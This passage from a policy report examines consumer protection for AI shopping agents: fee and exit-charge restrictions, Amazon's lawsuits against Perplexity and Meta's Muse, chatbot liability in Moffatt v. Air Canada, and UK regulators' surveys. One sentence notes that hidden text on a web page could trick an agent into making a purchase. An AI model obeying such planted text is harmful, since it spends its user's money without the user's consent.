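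*The Impact of Non-Competes on Wages and Job Tenure* (2026) followed people who signed a non-compete and found that, over four years, wages grew more slowly for those with little education but faster for those with more. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* adds that firms invest more in training and equipment where courts enforce these clauses. Oregon's decision to protect mainly hourly and lower-paid workers fits this evidence better than a ban covering all workers would.

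### Overlooked terms and spare profit

Agarwal and colleagues argue that limiting a fee lowers the total cost only if customers partly overlook the fee and competition is imperfect. If customers notice every charge, a bank can move the lost fee into the interest rate without losing any of them. If competition has already removed all profit, the bank has to do this. The theory gives some support to the view that bans work on terms people overlook and fail on prices they knowingly accept, but it adds imperfect competition as a second condition.

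Both conditions probably held for credit cards. Banks earned 7.9% of the average balance on customers with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.6% on customers as a whole, so they had profit to give up. Payday borrowers, by contrast, know that they will pay $15 per $100 borrowed, and Zinman saw no compelling evidence that lenders were making excess profits. Oregon also set the maximum charge per day of borrowing about 70% below the usual price.

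These studies can't separate the effect of awareness from that of profit or the size of the cut. Evidence from a cap on the debit card fees that merchants pay suggests that awareness isn't decisive. Merchants presumably notice those fees, yet Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding that banks recovered only about 30% of the revenue they lost. The studies also measured different things, which may explain some of the contrast between good and bad restrictions. The card study didn't survey borrowers about how they were coping, and the loan studies didn't calculate how much people saved in total at the lower price.

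For the four fridge proposals, spare profit is easier to judge than awareness. In (c), a $600 cap would still leave the seller $150 above its cost, so the seller would have little reason to turn the tenant away. A $460 cap would be more like Oregon's cap, because it would leave only $10.

Proposal (b) is closer to a payday loan than to a credit card fee. The tenant in effect borrows most of the price, so banning the exit fee could end the offer, much as Oregon's cap led payday lenders to close outlets. The non-compete studies give only weak support for such a ban. *Clause and Effect* found no evidence that workers chose jobs with non-competes for higher pay, whereas the tenant gets a large discount for accepting the exit fee. A law could bar terms that restrict leaving only when the seller has given nothing in return.

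### Whether agents make hidden fees visible

An AI agent can read every term, so the first of Agarwal and colleagues' conditions might fail. If every cardholder's agent added the likely fees to the interest and chose the cheapest card, a bank that lost $57.69 in fees could charge $57.69 more in interest and keep its customers. Limiting the fee would then shift costs between customers, as in the earlier exit-fee example, without lowering them overall.

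But an agent told to find the lowest price might read about a $600 exit fee and still pick the $1 fridge. A regulator could test whether an agent ignores fees it has read by offering it two identical fridges, one for $500 and the other for $450 plus an unavoidable $50 delivery charge. If the agent usually picks the second, its user is still exposed to hidden fees. Agents in Microsoft's simulated market strongly preferred the first offer, which is a related worry because agents that don't compare offers leave sellers with the market power that makes fee limits useful.

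Some fees also have little to do with attention. At least three-quarters of the borrowers in Zinman's surveys had paid a bill late in the previous three months. An agent can send reminders and move money between accounts, but it can't pay a bill when the accounts are empty. Limiting late fees would work partly as insurance for these people. Everyone would pay slightly more so that those who run short pay less.

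The case against terms that restrict leaving depends less on whether anyone reads them. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced pay and job moves, and also affected workers across state borders. Workers who can't leave have less to bargain with. Exit fees could affect shoppers similarly. If most households in a town have five-year service contracts, a new repair firm has few customers to win and may never open. A tenant whose agent refused the exit fee would still have fewer firms to choose from.

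Disclosure had a weak effect on cardholders, but it may work better on agents. Many people who bank online never open the full statement that shows the three-year payment. An agent would see that statement every month and could pay the amount automatically if the user had the money.

### Sellers that redesign around a ban

Firms adjusted to all these laws, usually within months. Banks charged about $40 for a late payment before the limit and mostly $25 when it began. Within three months, $35 fees were more common, because more customers had been late once and the rule allowed the higher amount for a second late payment. After Oregon's non-compete ban, workers became 4% to 5% more likely to receive a salary instead of an hourly wage. According to ProMarket, this change was most noticeable just above the income threshold, where employers could still bind salaried workers to non-competes.

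Sellers' agents could find such gaps much faster. If a law banned exit fees on appliance contracts, an agent could try a refundable deposit on some customers, a minimum number of paid repairs on others and a charge for collecting the fridge on the rest. The seller might know by evening which one kept the most customers from leaving. Oregon's wage gain took five years to reach 6%, and a narrow rule for agents could be useless long before anyone measured its effect.

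This favours a broad standard, such as a rule that leaving may not cost the customer more than the seller has yet to recover, whatever the charge is called. That rule would cover all three substitutes. The seller in (b) could still recover what it had spent on the fridge, so the $1 offer could remain available.

The Illinois cap on loan prices counted every fee, and the law also barred lenders from using a partner bank to get around it. This breadth made the cap hard to evade, but it also kept lenders from charging enough to make many small loans worth offering. A rule with more loopholes might have kept some $500 loans available. A broad limit on price therefore needs to be generous, while a broad limit on exit charges can be stricter as long as sellers can recover what they have spent.

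Standards are also harder to apply than numbers. A tenant can see that a $40 late fee is above $25, but can't easily find out how much of a fridge's cost the seller has recovered. The CARD Act used both a standard and numbers. It required penalty fees to be "reasonable and proportional", and the rules under it gave amounts of $25 and $35. Banks moved their fees to those amounts, and sellers' agents would probably do the same, so regulators would have to choose the figures carefully. But a small shop's agent could follow a fixed figure without legal advice, and the standard would still cover charges nobody had foreseen.

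Legislators could make a restriction's effects easier to measure by recording prices and terms before it begins. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover consumers but not businesses, so researchers could compare what sellers' agents offer to households and to small firms, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer and small-business credit cards.

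## Disputes and surveys involving agents already in use

Court disputes over shopping agents have so far concerned which websites the agents may enter more than the deals they make there. The main case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a shopper's account and place orders. No court appears to have ruled yet on a bad bargain that a shopper's own agent accepted. The closest evidence comes from a Canadian ruling about an airline's chatbot, a few complaints, and surveys of what people would let an agent do.

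### Who enters the shop

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and California anti-hacking laws, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser broke both rules by working inside customers' accounts and appearing to be an ordinary customer. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until trial. It barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it.

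On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for using the page. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate with Amazon's. The court concluded that the shopper accesses the site with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the one accessing it, because the federal statute covers access by people and the assistant is "a tool, not a person".

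The court was also cautious because the federal statute carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading of it might have made criminals of shoppers who sent an agent to the site. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court refused to rehear the case.

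Agents with a different design may get less protection. Meta's Muse works in a virtual machine with its own browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). If Meta runs that machine, Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly, which Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid.

Amazon has since amended its lawsuit. At the start of December a federal judge dismissed part of it but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court left open claims based on contract and on other kinds of wrongdoing, so Perplexity could still lose.

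### A ban in the shop's terms

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, describes the appeals court's opinion as deliberately narrow. In a footnote, the court said that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms with users. Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 20 September, it began telling shoppers who sent Muse to its site that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

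Amazon complained that Meta had given no notice, and that Meta's agent, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that these complaints are all about Meta, but the terms bind the shopper.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning thus helps Perplexity but leaves its users at legal risk. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against them. Suing a shopper would hardly be worthwhile, since Amazon would struggle to prove that it suffered a loss when someone bought its goods. Closing the shopper's account would be a stronger sanction. A customer who stood to lose a prepaid membership and a library of e-books might well give up the agent. A platform that is hard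 to leave would therefore have power over how its customers shop.

An American court probably wouldn't find a ban on agents unconscionable, because customers can still buy the same goods without an agent, even though they can't negotiate the ban. The Ninth Circuit has upheld Amazon's Conditions of Use against a claim of unconscionability, though that dispute was about compulsory arbitration (Proskauer, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Claim That Amazon's Terms and Conditions Are an Unconscionable*, 2017).

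The European test for unfair terms gives shoppers a better argument against a ban on agents, because the ban doesn't set a price and shoppers didn't negotiate it. But the EU's highest court assesses imbalance by comparing the customer's position under the term with their position under national law without it. Shops are generally free to turn agents away, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would not change that.

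A court would also consider Amazon's reasons. Security is a good reason to make agents identify themselves and protect passwords, but a weaker reason to exclude every outside agent, especially for a company that has its own shopping assistant and earned over $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which agents don't look at. In Amazon's favour, The Paypers notes that Amazon's Buy for Me service, which shops on other brands' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

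Sellers could also offer worse prices to shoppers whose agents identify themselves. In the bargaining experiment with labelled opponents, people offered less to those labelled AI. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if sellers had to offer them the same prices as other customers.

Even if a court struck out the ban, Amazon could still block any agent it detected. The ban matters most against agents like Comet, which Amazon's technical blocks failed to stop. The tenant would gain more if platforms had a duty to admit agents, which Pattison and colleagues propose, than from a ruling that the ban was unfair.

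Bans may become more common. In Mondaq (2026), lawyers advise retailers to explicitly prohibit automated agents in their terms. But Shopify lets Muse complete purchases, and Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and the electrical retailer Currys have signed agreements with Meta, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). The agreements make it easier for Muse to use these companies' apps and websites. On other sites it has to navigate without this help, which may well be slower. If so, an agent with the first-offer bias that Microsoft found could choose a partner's fridge even when a smaller shop had a cheaper one.

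### Who answers for the software's mistakes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said they could not claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

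The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot had changed the contract or whether anyone at the airline knew about the answer. Negligent misrepresentation is therefore much easier to use against a seller's software than the claim of mistake in *Quoine*, but the decision doesn't bind other courts.

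Buyers who use agents may find it harder to prove that they reasonably relied on a statement. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another, but a seller might expect an agent to do so.

Target's terms make shoppers responsible for mistakes by their own software. This resembles the rule in *Moffatt* in that each side answers for its own program, but the airline chose its chatbot and could test it, while a shopper can do little to test an agent. Taken literally, the terms would also make the shopper pay if hidden text on a web page had tricked the agent into buying.

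British regulators have already questioned terms of this kind. On 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain, the CMA (2026) stated that an agent's terms should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer after several weeks of talks, though the CMA did not specify the changes. These changes protect every British user, including people who would never sue over a small loss. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta has also agreed to voluntary monitoring by the data protection regulator. Monitoring matters because an update can let an agent do things that nobody reviewed at the launch.

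Other disputes offer little evidence about contract terms. The complaint about Muse and the keyboard concerned approval. Comet users filed a proposed class action in November over the collection of their browsing data, according to *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026). The small number of cases is only weak evidence that agents make good deals, because few people would sue over $400.

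### What people would let an agent do

The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with Britain's regulators for data protection, financial services and communications. In a joint statement in October 2026, the regulators warned that agents could increase existing risks, such as fraud and misleading recommendations, and create new ones. The DRCF (2026) then wrote to ministers on 16 November. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that some firms had not approached regulators early or openly.

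The forum also published a report on consumers and AI, which Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises. In one survey it cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The report found that people worry much more about payments they can't reverse than about a bad café recommendation.

Figures for buying with AI agents vary widely across American surveys. Avaya's *What Your Customers Really Think About AI Agency* describes a survey of 558 adults by a customer-service software company. EMARKETER's *Brands have a bigger AI opportunity in discovery than transactions* and Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* report surveys by the e-commerce company ESW and the logistics firm Radial.

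| What people would accept | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI buying within a limit they set, without asking again | 8% | Avaya |
| AI placing an order for them | 11% | Lewis Silkin |
| AI-powered payments | 24% | EMARKETER |
| Placing orders through an AI assistant | 58% | Chain Store Age |

Differences in the wording of the questions probably explain much of the range. Radial's question allows for the shopper to approve each order, which 53% of its respondents would insist on, while Avaya's question excludes such approval. Avaya also asked people to pick from a list of actions, and people usually pick fewer items from a list than they would accept if asked about each one separately.

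In Avaya's survey, 41% of respondents would let AI start a refund they were eligible for without asking them again, five times the share who would let it buy something. This suggests that asking before each purchase is a sensible default, though it won't help people who approve without reading.

People are more willing to delegate credit applications. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit* (2026) surveyed 2,304 US consumers in August and September. It found that 63% would let an agent compare credit offers and 49% would let it complete and submit an application, if they gave the final approval. Credit can tie a borrower to a lender for years, so a mistake could cost more than an unwanted purchase.

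Younger people generally trust agents more. Among Generation Z, 63% would let an agent submit a credit application, compared with 30% of baby boomers and older people. In a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested. This share was 65% among baby boomers and 34% among millennials (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

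Income matters more for judging who needs protection, but figures on it are scarce. The National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* reports that higher-income, highly educated and white-collar people appear to be the main users. However, Webster's *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (2026) reports that experience with AI and "pressure" predict who will hand over control first. If that includes pressure from a lack of time or money, people like the tenant could soon delegate more, and they can least afford a bad deal.

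### Losses that users don't report

Surveys of the general public include too few people who have bought through an AI assistant to measure harm. In Radial's research, only 6% of consumers had ordered this way. At that rate, a survey of 2,000 people would include about 120 buyers. If one in 20 of them had accepted a grossly unfair deal, that would be six people, too few to compare rich and poor users.

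Those six would also have to know about it, and people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's office market apparently didn't. So high satisfaction would be poor evidence that agents get good prices.

Consumers can end up keeping an agent that serves them worse. In another survey in the regulators' report, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Suppose one agent pays fair prices but once orders a fridge that doesn't fit the kitchen, while another always orders the right item but pays 12% too much. Many users would drop the first agent and keep the second, because the wrong fridge is easier to notice than the high prices. Providers therefore have more reason to prevent visible errors than to bargain well.

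The CMA and its fellow regulators now have an online form for reporting problems with agents. It should help them find unauthorised purchases and confusing settings, but it will miss most overcharging for the same reason that surveys do. Some people who responded to the regulators wanted traceable logs of agents' actions. If those logs included prices, regulators could look for overcharging without waiting for complaints.
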